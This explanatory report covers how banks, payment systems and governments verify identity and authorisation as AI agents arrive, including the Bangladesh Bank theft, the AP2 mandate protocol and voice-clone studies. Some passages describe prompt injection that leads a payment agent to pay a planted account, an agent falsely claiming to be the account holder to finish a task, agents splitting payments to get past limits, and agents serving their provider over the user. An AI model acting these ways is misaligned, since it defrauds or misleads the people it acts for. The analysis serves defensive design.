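# AI agents that impersonate people and manipulate identity checks: risks to finance and government

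## How do banks, payment systems and governments know whom they are dealing with?

When someone asks a bank, payment company or government office to open an account, move money or pay a pension, usually from a phone, the institution has to work out who is asking, whether they are entitled to what they want, and who is responsible if the request turns out to be false. Trust infrastructure means the shared identity checks, credentials, payment rules and records that let strangers rely on each other's claims. For example, a landlord can accept money from a tenant's bank without knowing anything about that bank.

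AI agents have begun to use banking, payment and government systems that were built for people. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as logging in or paying, with little human input. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The principal may be a bank customer, a company treasurer or a thief, and their agents can look much alike to the institution they connect to.

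### From proving an identity to moving money

Identity proofing establishes, usually once, that an applicant is a particular real person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the identity guidelines that federal agencies follow, describes three steps in its *Identity Proofing Overview*. In resolution, the identity service collects one or two documents and enough personal details to single out one person in the population it serves. In validation, it checks that the documents are genuine and that the details match an authoritative record, such as a state motor vehicle department's. In verification, it confirms that the applicant is the person the documents describe, for instance by comparing a live face with the photograph on a document or by sending a code to a phone. NIST forbids quizzes about personal history for this last step. Banks do similar work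 under their know your customer (KYC) duty, the legal obligation to identify customers and understand their activity.

After enrolment, authentication repeatedly checks that whoever is acting now is the party who enrolled. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe this as confirming that a claimant is a previously authenticated subscriber. Multifactor authentication uses at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the person knows, something they have, and a bodily trait. Authentication can't correct a mistake made at enrolment. An impostor who opened an account in someone else's name can pass every later login, because the impostor is the enrolled party.

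Authorisation is permission for a particular action and is separate from identity. A junior clerk can log in under her own name, with every authentication factor correct, and still have no right to approve a $10 million transfer. A mandate is a recorded, limited permission that a principal gives an agent. Settlement moves the money between institutions, and settlement finality is the point after which nobody can legally undo the payment. Audit is the review of records to find out who did what and who is accountable for it.

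### An instant transfer

Suppose a tenant pays $900 in rent on a Sunday night through FedNow, the US central bank's service for instant payments between banks. Before the service launched, the Federal Reserve (2020) set out the steps in such a payment in a design notice.

The tenant enters the payment in her bank's app. Her bank screens it by its own rules, which can include authenticating her, validating the payment and looking for signs of fraud. The bank then sends a message to FedNow, where software checks the message's format, among other things. FedNow passes the contents to the landlord's bank, which confirms that it holds the account and intends to accept the payment. If that bank has a legal or compliance concern, it can take extra time. FedNow then debits her bank's account at the Federal Reserve, credits the other bank's and notifies both. The landlord's bank has to make the money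 available almost immediately. The whole process takes seconds, and FedNow rejects any transaction that exceeds a set time limit.

Only the tenant's own bank can check whether the tenant is really the one paying. A thief's message would pass FedNow's format check as easily as hers, and the landlord's bank mainly confirms that an account exists. Once the payment settles, it is final. The tenant's bank can request its return, but the receiving bank investigates and may decline. This is why the ABA Banking Journal (2025) advised banks joining FedNow to catch fraud as early as possible in the payment flow. The Federal Reserve first proposed capping each payment at $25,000, partly to limit the size of any fraud. Commenters objected that this would exclude large business payments, and the Board decided instead to set a limit in line with market practice.

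### A benefit claim

A worker who claims unemployment benefit from a US state goes through the same functions in a different arrangement. The state agency, or a contractor, first proofs her identity. If it follows NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, it also checks death records, to stop anyone claiming as a dead person, and runs software to detect bots. She then receives a login, and the agency authenticates her each time she returns to certify that she is still out of work.

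Authorisation here means deciding whether the claimant is entitled to the money, and the agency makes that decision. Staff or software compare the claim with the wages the claimant's employers reported, and ask the last employer why the job ended. NIST's guidelines do not cover this decision. Someone whose identity is fully proven may still have no right to the money, and a thief who takes over the identity of someone who was laid off may pass the entitlement check with no further effort, because the wage records are real. The agency then pays into a bank account or onto a card, and relies on another institution to have identified the holder. Audit comes last, when officials match claims against new payroll data or an employer complains about a claim in the name of someone who never left the job.

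The customer authorises the rent payment from her own money, whereas an official authorises the benefit payment from public money, relying on records that other people supplied.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves showed that a payment order can be authenticated without being authorised. Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and gave payment orders over SWIFT, a messaging network that more than 11,000 financial institutions use. According to The Daily Star's *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation, hackers obtained the credentials of a SWIFT operator in Dhaka, installed malware and made several short test logins in late January. They started sending orders on Thursday 4 February, when most staff had gone home and the Bangladeshi weekend was about to begin.

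The New York Fed's systems at first rejected all 35 orders because they did not name the intermediary banks that the money had to pass through. The hackers corrected the format and again sent 35 orders, worth about $951 million in total. Five went through automatically and moved $101 million, of which $81 million went to four accounts in the Philippines and $20 million to one in Sri Lanka. The New York Fed held back the other 30, worth $850 million.

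The New York Fed's *Statement on Media Reports About Bangladesh* (2016) described the payment instructions as "fully authenticated" by SWIFT. This was accurate, because the credentials were real and the messages came through the proper channel, but nobody with authority at Bangladesh Bank had decided to send the money. The New York Fed ran further checks on authenticated orders, but its officials told Congress that these were meant to keep the Fed from paying anyone under US sanctions, not to protect customers from unauthorised transfers, according to The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role*. Under the standard contract, The Express Tribune reported, the New York Fed was liable for an unauthorised payment only if it departed from the agreed authentication or failed to act in good faith.

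The $850 million was saved largely by luck. The address of the Philippine bank contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Sanctions screening flagged several of the pending orders, and the employees who then read them found the whole group suspicious. The Fed's letter to Congress dates the flags to the afternoon of 4 February, while Reuters' sources placed the Jupiter alarm on the following day. ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* credits the return of the $20 million to Pan Asia Bank in Sri Lanka, where the sum looked too large for the country, and Deutsche Bank, which stopped the payment over a typing error.

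Much of the stolen $81 million passed through casinos in Manila, and most of it was still missing when Reuters investigated. There had been clear warning signs. Over the eight months to January, Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 payment instructions, fewer than two per working day, and none paid an individual. Then 35 arrived within about four hours, most of them to individuals. Card companies could detect such a change as it happened, but the New York Fed usually reviewed payments the day after.

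Fortune (2016) reported that for a time afterwards the New York Fed cleared payment orders from Dhaka only after phoning one of two or three named officials and checking the voice against a stored sample. The Fed wanted to drop the calls because they delayed genuine payments.

### What the checks take for granted

The transfer, the claim and the theft all rest on five assumptions that people seldom had reason to spell out.

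One assumption behind identity checks is that each identity belongs to one person and each person has only one. NIST's resolution step is meant to identify a unique individual, and its fraud guidance recommends recognising devices that have enrolled before. Many rules, such as one benefit per claimant or a lending limit per borrower, implicitly depend on this assumption. A Sybil identity is one of several identities that look independent but that one party controls. A person with fifty of them can collect a benefit fifty times, because each identity stays within the limit of one.

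Identity checks also depend on fakes being hard to make. NIST accepts documents with features that make them difficult to reproduce, and it describes stronger authentication as requiring attackers to have better capabilities and spend greater resources. By that reasoning, a check gets weaker when good fakes become easier to make, even if the check itself doesn't change. Deepfakes, which are AI-generated voices, images or videos that imitate real people, threaten to weaken checks in this way. The latest revision of NIST's guidelines, completed in July 2025, added controls against forged media.

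Dual control, which requires two people to approve an action, works better when the approvers do not make the same mistakes. Suppose each approver misses one false request in twenty. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about one in four hundred. If they make the same mistakes, because they read the same hacked screen or ask the same AI model for advice, both will miss one in twenty, the same as a single approver. NIST requires identity services to guard against collusion by their own staff for a related reason. In 2016 the $20 million came back because employees at other banks, whose screens the hackers did not control, checked the order independently.

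The theft shows the assumption about speed most clearly. The New York Fed's first query reached Dhaka at nearly four in the morning on a weekend, when nobody was there, and the hackers had sabotaged the bank's incoming messages anyway. But the thieves did not get the Philippine money until 9 February, five days after the first alarm, so a working hotline might have saved it. An instant payment leaves no such interval. NIST also suggests fraud checks that flag an unusual pace of transactions as a possible sign of attack. These checks work less well once honest customers have software that acts at the same pace.

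Last, records should lead back to someone accountable, but this is often slow even when every party is human. Bangladesh Bank sued in a US federal court in 2019 and alleged that the hackers were North Korean, according to Willkie's *National bank of Bangladesh sues to recover funds* (2019). It later sued Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation, the Philippine bank that received the $81 million, in a New York state court, which was still issuing orders about sealed documents in April 2026, as New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026) shows. By then a court in Dhaka had ordered the confiscation of $81 million from the same bank, The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025) reported. In November 2026 the Bangladeshi investigators' report was postponed for the hundredth time, according to bdnews24 (2026).

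### Why agents fit badly into payment systems

Payment systems are deterministic, so the same valid instruction under the same rules always produces the same result. AI agents, by contrast, can give different answers to identical requests. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, attributes this to the way language models produce text piece by piece, picking each piece from a range of possibilities weighted by probability. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but in Davidovic and Tourpe's view this still does not guarantee the reproducibility that authorisation and settlement need.

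Payment systems need consistent decisions for legal as much as technical reasons. If a bank refuses one payment and accepts an identical one, a court or an auditor will want to know which rule made the difference. People use judgement when they write the rules, for instance when they draw up a sanctions list, but the software then applies them mechanically, and anyone can replay the decision.

Davidovic and Tourpe give the example of a buyer who tells an agent to get the latest book on some topic, whenever it appears, at the best price. The buyer has expressed a wish and some limits but has not approved any particular purchase. They point out that most payment regimes require an order to be traceable to an authorised instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. They propose keeping the AI agent separate from the systems that check and settle payments. The agent searches,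 compares and proposes a purchase, fixed rules test the proposal against the buyer's mandate, and the payment settles only if it passes. New protocols for agent payments try to put this into practice. Davidovic and Tourpe offer the separation as a design principle and do not claim that all existing systems work this way.

The principle is sensible, but the 2016 theft shows its limit. The five orders that got through had passed every deterministic test. A fixed rule that tests the wrong thing will consistently give the wrong answer.

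Agents also have a weakness that ordinary payment software largely lacks. A payment message has separate fields, so text in the note to the recipient cannot change the amount. A language model receives its principal's instructions and the web page or email it is working on as one run of text, with no firm barrier between them. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text where an AI system will read it and take it for an instruction. If an invoice contains a line telling the reader to pay a different account, an agent may comply, though a person would probably find the request odd.

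### Three different threats

The phrase "rogue agents" covers at least three different situations, and a control that works for one can be useless for another.

In the most familiar case, a criminal directs an agent to commit fraud. The agent does work that the criminal would otherwise do by hand or pay others to do, such as filling in applications, keeping up conversations or trying stolen passwords. Identity proofing and authentication are the natural defences, because the agent has to pass as someone it does not represent.

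A customer's own agent can also exceed its permission. Authentication succeeds, as it should, because the customer connected the agent to the account. The agent then buys the wrong thing, spends too much or pays someone it wasn't authorized to pay, because of a misunderstanding, a model error or a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, a criminal manipulates the agent without having to impersonate the customer. Only checking each action against limits the customer set has much chance of catching these actions.

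An agent may deceive without being told to while carrying out a task its principal gave it for ordinary reasons. For example, an agent asked to recover a lost account may meet a form asking whether the applicant is the account holder in person, and tick yes because it must do so to finish. Fraud law generally requires someone who meant to deceive, and here there may be no such person. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, describes the same difficulty with AI in finance generally, where many enforcement procedures depend on identifying a person with legal responsibility.

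Any of the three can cause losses without endangering the financial system. Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads until the system can no longer provide services the economy or public needs. The Bangladesh theft came nowhere near that, and the New York Fed carried on handling about $800 billion of payments a day. Cecchetti and colleagues trace systemic risk in finance to five sources: liquidity mismatches (promises to pay out cash sooner than assets can raise it), common exposures, interconnectedness, a lack of substitutes for key services, and leverage. Impersonation is not one of the five, so it would have to create systemic risk through one of them, for example by disabling an identity service that many banks share or by frightening depositors into a run. Cecchetti and colleagues also rank eleven features of AI by their importance for systemic risk. The difficulty of monitoring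 AI systems comes first, the widespread use of similar models third, and malicious use seventh.

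## How can a bank tell a customer's own software agent from an impostor?

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent her online banking password and asks it to pay the electricity bill every month. The bank sees someone log in with her password from an unfamiliar computer and make a payment, which is also what it would see if a thief had the password. Only the customer's conversation with her agent would show that she authorized the payment, and the bank has no access to that conversation.

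### Why the usual checks fit agents badly

The KYC checks a bank ran when a customer opened her account do not show which company made her agent, where the software runs or who else can give it orders. An agent can also suddenly change her usual pattern of activity. Davidovic and Tourpe mention agents that continually move a customer's money into whichever account pays the most. Anti-money-laundering staff watch for funds that pass quickly through an account, so these transfers could trigger the same alert as a criminal's.

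Multifactor authentication has a similar problem, because it assumes that a human explicitly approves each transaction. Suppose the bank texts a one-time code to the customer's phone. If the agent can read her messages, it holds both the password and the code, so the two factors no longer come from separate places. If it can't, it has to ask her for the code, and she gets used to giving codes to whoever asks, a habit that many phone scams rely on. A fingerprint check on her own phone avoids both problems, but then the agent can't log in while she is asleep or at work, which makes it much less useful.

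Many banks also give each session a fraud score based on behaviour, such as typing rhythm, mouse movements and the order in which someone opens pages. An agent has no typing rhythm to compare with the customer's. The Digital Transactions commentary *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this the biggest technical challenge in spotting fraud by agents, because banks built their controls on the assumption that a human is behind every session.

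A better bot detector would not help a bank distinguish customers' agents from impostors. Suppose software runs 1,000 of a bank's online sessions in a day. If no customers use agents, nearly all of those sessions are attacks and the bank can stop them. If customers' agents run 990 of them and thieves run the other 10, only 1% of the sessions flagged by a perfect bot detector belong to thieves.

### What banks reported in autumn 2026

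*Scoop*, an Axios report of 22 October (Mills, 2026), found that major US banks were detecting third-party AI agents that had entered customer accounts without the banks' authorisation. In most cases the customer had agreed and handed over the login, but this still broke most banks' rules, which require customers to log in themselves. Some banks had also tracked agents that phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

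Executives told Mills that the situation was horrifying, but Mills's report relies mainly on unnamed sources and gives no count of agents or accounts and no example of money lost. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although sources said it had begun to block third-party agents. Both statements can be true, because an agent that a customer has given access to is not rogue in the usual sense.

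The claim about agents acting independently is the hardest to assess, because a bank that can't see an agent's instructions can't easily tell whether the agent ignored them. According to the same sources, many banks can't determine whether a user directed an agent's actions. One executive said banks struggle to tell whether a customer authorised an agent or it gained access some other way.

A month earlier, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank had published a joint report on the use of AI agents for shopping. According to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, the banks said that customers were enthusiastic but that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They worried about agents that ask for card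 details and type them straight into websites, and about agents that steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. Among other things, they proposed mandatory disclosure when an AI agent is involved in a transaction.

Bank of America restricts agents in its accounts but also wants to make shopping by agents work. These positions are compatible because a card purchase exposes one payment, which the customer can usually dispute, while a banking password can expose everything she has at the bank.

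### Blocking agents or admitting them

Mills reported that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting agents, and a spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. The banks have good reason to be cautious, because a password doesn't limit what an agent can do. An agent that only needs to pay the electricity company can also empty the savings account or change the postal address. Davidovic and Tourpe add that a service which stores bank logins, card numbers and wallet keys for its users becomes a highly concentrated point of vulnerability. Blocking agents also lets banks keep treating automated sessions as probable attacks.

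But a bank can block only the agents it recognises. It will block the honest ones that identify themselves first, which gives their makers a reason to stop identifying them. Akoya (2026), which sells banks a controlled data connection and so has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that agents will get the data they need anyway, and that a bank without such a connection will no longer know who is accessing it. Banks also face commercial pressure. People interviewed for American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* warned that banks could lose deposits to firms such as Robinhood and Coinbase, which already let agents manage customers' investments.

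Banks already have a controlled way to give other software access to a customer's account. When a customer connects a budgeting app such as Quicken, she can log in on the bank's own page and choose what the app may see. The bank then gives the app a token, a digital pass that allows only the access she chose. The bank can cancel the token without changing her password. Web standards such as OAuth 2.0 define this process. The app never receives the password, and the bank knows which app is requesting access and which customer connected it.

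Most banks have approved such read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, according to Mills. An agent with read-only access cannot move money, but it could still leak what it reads. A list of recent payments would help a thief who later phones the customer pretending to be her bank.

Letting an agent pay requires tighter limits. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Robinhood's accounts for agents keep the agent's funds separate from the customer's other money, set limits and include a kill switch, but the customer bears the risk. Athinathan, one of the article's experts, urged banks to send all agents through a controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules.

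A controlled channel also makes blocking more effective. Once customers have an approved way to connect an agent, a bank can refuse every automated login at the password page, because few legitimate agents would need to use it. But the bank decides which agents get in and could favour its own. The six banks' report accepted that shoppers and merchants should be free to choose which AI shopping services they use, and that different systems should work together.

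### The gap between a wish and an instruction

A bank that uses a controlled channel learns which agent is calling and for whom, but it may still not know whether the customer wanted a particular payment. The customer may have given the agent a standing permission, such as "pay my household bills", rather than an instruction, such as "send $143.20 to the electricity company on Friday". Davidovic and Tourpe call the difference between the two the instruction gap. When it causes problems, they expect unforeseen payments for account holders, disputes for payment companies and operational strain on payment systems. They consider it a market failure that could justify public intervention.

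Davidovic and Tourpe propose three layers to keep agents apart from the systems that check and settle payments. In the intent layer, the agent reads the customer's electricity bill, works out the amount and due date, and writes a machine-readable payment proposal. In the authorisation layer, fixed rules compare the proposal with the customer's mandate, checking, for example, that the payee is on her list, the amount is under $200 and this is the only payment to that company this month. The usual sanctions and fraud checks run alongside. If the proposal fails, the system rejects it or returns it to the agent for revision. In the settlement layer, the payment system carries out the approved instruction without changing or reinterpreting it. They concede that agents could do limited work there, such as reconciling records, but prefer to keep them out for legal certainty.

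The model makes clear where an agent's freedom should end, but it leaves two problems. An agent whose proposal is returned for revision can keep trying until something passes, for example by splitting a large payment into several small ones, so the rules need to limit running totals as well as single payments. The more serious problem is that somebody, often the agent, has to turn the customer's wish into a mandate and may get it wrong.

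Experts disagree about how much of the gap is legal. Davidovic and Tourpe think payment law needs broader concepts of authorisation. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of identifiers for companies, argues that existing law can already allocate responsibility, but that there is no practical way to prove that someone delegated authority. GLEIF has an interest in promoting identifiers, but under either view the next step is to create a trustworthy record of the delegation, because a court would need one.

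### One purchase with a price limit

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to produce that record. Google announced it in September 2025 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the aim was to keep the protocol from depending on one company's platform. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, writes that today's payment infrastructure offers limited support for delegating authority to software, for lasting, machine-readable consent, and for verifiable evidence of what a user intended.

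AP2 relies on digital signatures. A signer has two linked keys, one secret and one public, and signs a document with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that secret key and that nobody has altered the document since. AP2 also uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a document's contents. Changing one character of the document changes its hash, so a second document can include the hash to identify the exact version of the first.

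In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a shopper tells an agent, "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The purchase below follows the procedure in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* for a customer who is not present when the agent pays.

The agent first drafts two mandates, which AP2 calls "open" because no particular purchase exists yet. The Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable shoes, the quantity and the permitted shops. The Payment Mandate lists the price range and the card. The agent has to tell the shopper what it thinks she wants it to buy.

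She reads the mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code without a language model. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both with her secret key, and she no longer needs to be present. The Payment Mandate contains a hash of the Checkout Mandate, so nobody can pair the price limit with a different shopping list. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use a stolen copy.

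Later, the price falls to $94. The agent puts the shoes in a basket, and the shop sends back a signed checkout document that states the item, price and terms. The agent compares it with the mandates, then signs two closed mandates with its own key, one accepting the checkout and one approving the payment. Each contains the hash of the shop's document.

The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, a company such as a digital wallet that holds the shopper's card details. The credential provider, sometimes with the card network's help, checks that $94 is within the range and that she allowed the card. It then issues a payment token for this purchase. At $105, it would refuse and return a receipt stating the error.

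The agent passes the token and the two Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the hash matches the document it signed and that the shoes are on the list. The shop's payment processor then checks that the token belongs to this checkout before taking the payment. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the shop signs one for the order.

So the shop checks the goods and the credential provider checks the price. Under AP2's privacy rules, each company sees only what it needs, so a shop that uses a separate payment processor doesn't have to learn that the shopper would have paid $99. If the shop isn't sure it can meet the request, it can ask her to confirm. The bank that issued the card can also challenge the payment with its existing checks for online purchases.

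If the customer were present at checkout, the procedure would be shorter. She would see the final $94 purchase and sign it herself, with no open mandates. This would close the instruction gap almost completely, but the agent would then be little more than a search tool.

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour, and the agent signs a purchase 19 seconds after the mandate is created. Someone waiting weeks for a sale would need a longer mandate, but that would also give anyone who takes control of the agent more time to misuse it.

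### What the records could prove

If the shopper later complains, an investigator can recompute the hash of the shop's document and check that both closed mandates refer to it and that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the records are evidence of what each party saw.

| Record | Who signs it | What it could show in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The customer's key, or that of the company behind the agent | That someone approved these shoes, these shops, this price range and this agent |
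| Checkout document | The shop | That the shop offered these shoes for $94 on these terms |
| Closed mandates | The agent | That the agent accepted that exact offer |
| Receipts | The shop and its payment processor | That the order and payment went through, or why they failed |

These records would settle many disputes. If the shop charged $120, its signature would show that it had offered $94. If two pairs arrived, the open mandate would show that the shopper had approved only one and that the shop should have refused the order. If she denied asking for any shoes, the signed mandate would be evidence against her, but it would prove only that someone had unlocked her phone or account. Identity proofing and authentication still have to connect the key to the person. Card network rules and the law, not AP2, determine who pays for a mistake.

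As the first row of the table shows, AP2 lets a trusted agent provider, the company that supplies the agent, sign the open mandates with its own key instead of the customer's. This is convenient because the customer needs no key of her own, and the documentation's sample mandate appears to work this way. But in a dispute between the customer and that company, the main evidence of her consent would be a statement signed by the company. AP2 also allows one company to fill several or all of the roles. The signatures are still checked the same way, but they no longer come from parties with different interests.

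The bank that issued the card will often be the first to hear a customer's complaint, but under AP2 only the agent or the shop can supply the Checkout Mandate, which records what the customer wanted to buy. The specification says an automatic way to retrieve the mandate would be very useful, but leaves this to a later version, along with how long anyone must keep the records.

### What the signatures leave open

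A signed mandate shows that the customer approved some text, but not that the text matched what she wanted. In a second example from AP2's documentation, someone asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A fixed rule can check the number of tickets and the price, but "close to the main stage" is harder to check. The standard rules for a Checkout Mandate cover which shops and items are acceptable, so the agent would have to turn "close" into a list of seats or sections. If it misreads the seating plan, the customer approves a list of section numbers and gets a poor view, even though every signature is valid.

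Some of a customer's wishes are hard to translate into a mandate that others can check. Davidovic and Tourpe's book buyer wanted the best price on any platform. Each shop can confirm its own price, but no company in the transaction has seen all the offers, so nobody can verify that the agent found the best one. The agent's maker may also have its own interests. Davidovic and Tourpe report that OpenAI introduced a 4% fee in early 2026 on purchases its agents complete, and they warn more generally that agents may put their provider's incentives ahead of their user's welfare. If an agent makes a biased choice within the limits of its mandate, the bias cannot be detected from the signatures.

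The signatures also don't show whether someone deceived the agent before it signed. A prompt injection or a false claim about a product can lead an agent to sign for the wrong thing. AP2's designers therefore treat the agent itself as a potential attacker and require fixed code, never a language model, to do the checking. With these checks, an agent deceived after the shopper has signed can still buy only a listed pair of shoes from a listed shop within the price range, so it can do far less damage than a thief with her banking password.

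It is worse if the agent is deceived before the customer signs, because it may then write a dishonest shop into the mandate. Her only protection is to notice the shop's unfamiliar name on the screen, and people who use an agent to save time may not read carefully. The shop's signature does not protect her, since a fraudulent shop can also sign its documents correctly.

AP2 also relies on the agent to follow the rule that it must not use an open mandate for a second purchase until it has received a refusal for the first. If the agent breaks this rule, the other companies can detect it only by tracking earlier purchases, which AP2 requires for mandates that allow repeat payments. A credential provider that kept no such record for single purchases could approve payments for two pairs of shoes at two shops.

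### Visa, Mastercard and "know your agent"

The card networks have concentrated on an earlier step in a purchase, identifying which agent has arrived. FStech's *Banks, bots and buying* describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a framework for secure communication between merchants and AI agents during transactions. Merchants need this because they have long blocked bots that scrape prices or buy up scarce stock, and a legitimate shopping agent can look much like one of those bots.

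Davidovic and Tourpe describe three main parts of the Visa and Mastercard programmes. The agent is registered, so its identity can be checked against an entry. It identifies itself with cryptographic signatures that an unregistered bot can't forge. It pays with a network token instead of the card number, so it never needs to hold the number, and the network can restrict the token. The purchase then goes through the network's usual authorisation. Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay have both tested purchases in which an agent decides what to buy within preset limits. AP2 adds a signed record of those limits that the other parties can check, so the schemes could work together.

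People in the industry call this sort of checking "know your agent", after "know your customer". In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov argued that banks must prepare to let agents in under controlled and compliant conditions. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest that regulators consider requiring financial agents to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities, so that there is always a company or person to hold responsible. An opinion piece in American Banker warned that the industry was developing payment systems for agents faster than ways to identify them. It compared this with the early years of online shopping, when merchants accepted card numbers long before they had good fraud controls, and fraud cost the industry billions.

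Registration helps a bank identify an agent, but it does not show that the agent is acting for the customer. A thief can give a stolen password to a genuine, registered assistant from a well-known company and tell it to transfer the customer's savings. The bank would correctly identify the agent and still pay the thief. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore want banks to check both the agent's identity and the authority that the user gave it.

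A bank can best establish that authority when the customer first connects the agent. It can authenticate her directly on its own page and record what she permits, then compare each later request with that record instead of guessing from typing rhythm. An impostor would then have to pass as the customer during that one session, so banks have good reason to make its identity check their strictest, perhaps using cryptographic credentials for people. They would also need to let her see and cancel the agents connected to her account, since a thief who gets through once could connect an agent that keeps working after she changes her password.

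### Adoption by late 2026

Shopping agents are already in use. OpenAI's Instant Checkout lets people buy products inside ChatGPT, and Amazon's "Buy for Me" completes purchases on other companies' websites. The British retailer John Lewis said in September that searches from AI agents had grown to 2.5% from 0.3% a year earlier, according to The Express Tribune. Those figures cover searches, which don't require a mandate, rather than purchases.

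Signed mandates are further behind. Lumar's *AP2*, a software company's tracking page, listed the protocol's adoption as "early pilots" in late July 2026, with no upward trend. The early adopters it named were still running trials or keeping the feature switched off for most users. This is a weak source, but the state of the standards is consistent with it. On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments by the end of the month. It was still working on how to establish that a consumer had delegated authority to an agent.

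Several schemes are also competing. American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* quoted one observer, Bareisis, who thought it natural for the leaders to launch their own protocols but said the standards must eventually converge to be used at scale. Until then, a shop may have to support several protocols, and a bank may receive different evidence depending on which agent its customer uses.

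Customers are cautious as well. Mastercard's *Encoding trust* found that one consumer in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. In a May 2026 survey for Visa, 23% of US consumers said they trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. The figure was 61% if Visa secured the transaction, a result in which Visa has an obvious interest.

The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk managers at British online retailers and found a widespread belief that agents were already buying on their sites. Far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance to respond. Shops have as much trouble as banks recognising agents, so the survey is better evidence of concern than of how many agents are buying.

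Bank accounts have had less attention than cards. AP2 started with cards and similar payments, in which the merchant collects the money, and its documentation leaves instant bank transfers for later. Most banks' approved channels for agents let them view accounts but not make payments. A customer who wants an agent to pay her electricity bill from her bank account may therefore find no approved way to do this, though she can give the agent her password in a few seconds.

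## How well can AI pass as a particular person?

If a bank records a customer's permission when she first connects her AI agent, it must confirm her identity in that session. It may ask her to speak, show her face to a phone camera or photograph her driving licence. People rely on the same kind of evidence informally when an accountant recognises the finance director on a video call, or a father recognises his daughter's voice on the phone. All these checks depend on a face, voice or document seeming right, and AI can now imitate all three cheaply.

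Any such check can let an impostor through (a false acceptance) or turn the real person away (a false rejection). Software that compares voices or faces gives each attempt a similarity score, and the bank sets the minimum score for a match. Raising the minimum stops more impostors but locks out more customers. Engineers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. If that rate is 2%, the system at that setting would reject 200 of 10,000 genuine customers and accept 200 of 10,000 impostors.

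### Voices

Voice authentication software converts a recording into numbers that describe how the speaker sounds, then measures how close they are to the numbers on file. Cloning software starts from a similar description. According to the Senate Aging Committee (2026), one network extracts characteristics such as tone and accent from a sample, often a social media video, and others use them to generate new speech. The clone therefore reproduces the features that the check measures. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that the idea of a "voiceprint" fails for this reason, since sounding like a customer doesn't prove that the customer spoke.

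*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested eleven publicly available speech models. Four of the models trained on labelled speakers had equal error rates below 2%. But the test labels a clone as the person it copies, so accepting a clone counts as correct. Tang and Groh expect a bank system trained on such labels to accept clones, including some that a human listener would hear as a stranger. A bank can use the equal error rate to judge how well its software separates one customer from another, but can learn very little from it about how the software handles clones.

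Tang and Groh also played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners, who said whether both came from the same person. The speakers were 100 public figures. Listeners answered "same" for 59% of pairs that matched a clone with a real recording of its source, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one speaker and 26% for recordings of two different people of the same gender and a similar age and accent. A listener strict enough to reject most clones would therefore also reject many genuine callers.

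Clones did better in an earlier experiment. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested copies of 220 voices made with the commercial service ElevenLabs. The 304 listeners judged a clone and the original speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, but rarely confused two similar-sounding strangers. Another 300 people, who judged whether single clips were real, caught 61% of the clones and called about a third of the real voices fake. These listeners knew that some clips were artificial, whereas a clerk taking a routine call usually has no such warning.

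*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of fake voices. Hearing examples beforehand barely improved their performance.

Most of these listeners did not know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone good enough to fool strangers may not convince a partner or close friend, who remembers the voice much more fully. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who knew a professor recognised the professor's cloned voice as a clone only 37% of the time. Both could be right, since few students know a professor's voice as well as they know a parent's.

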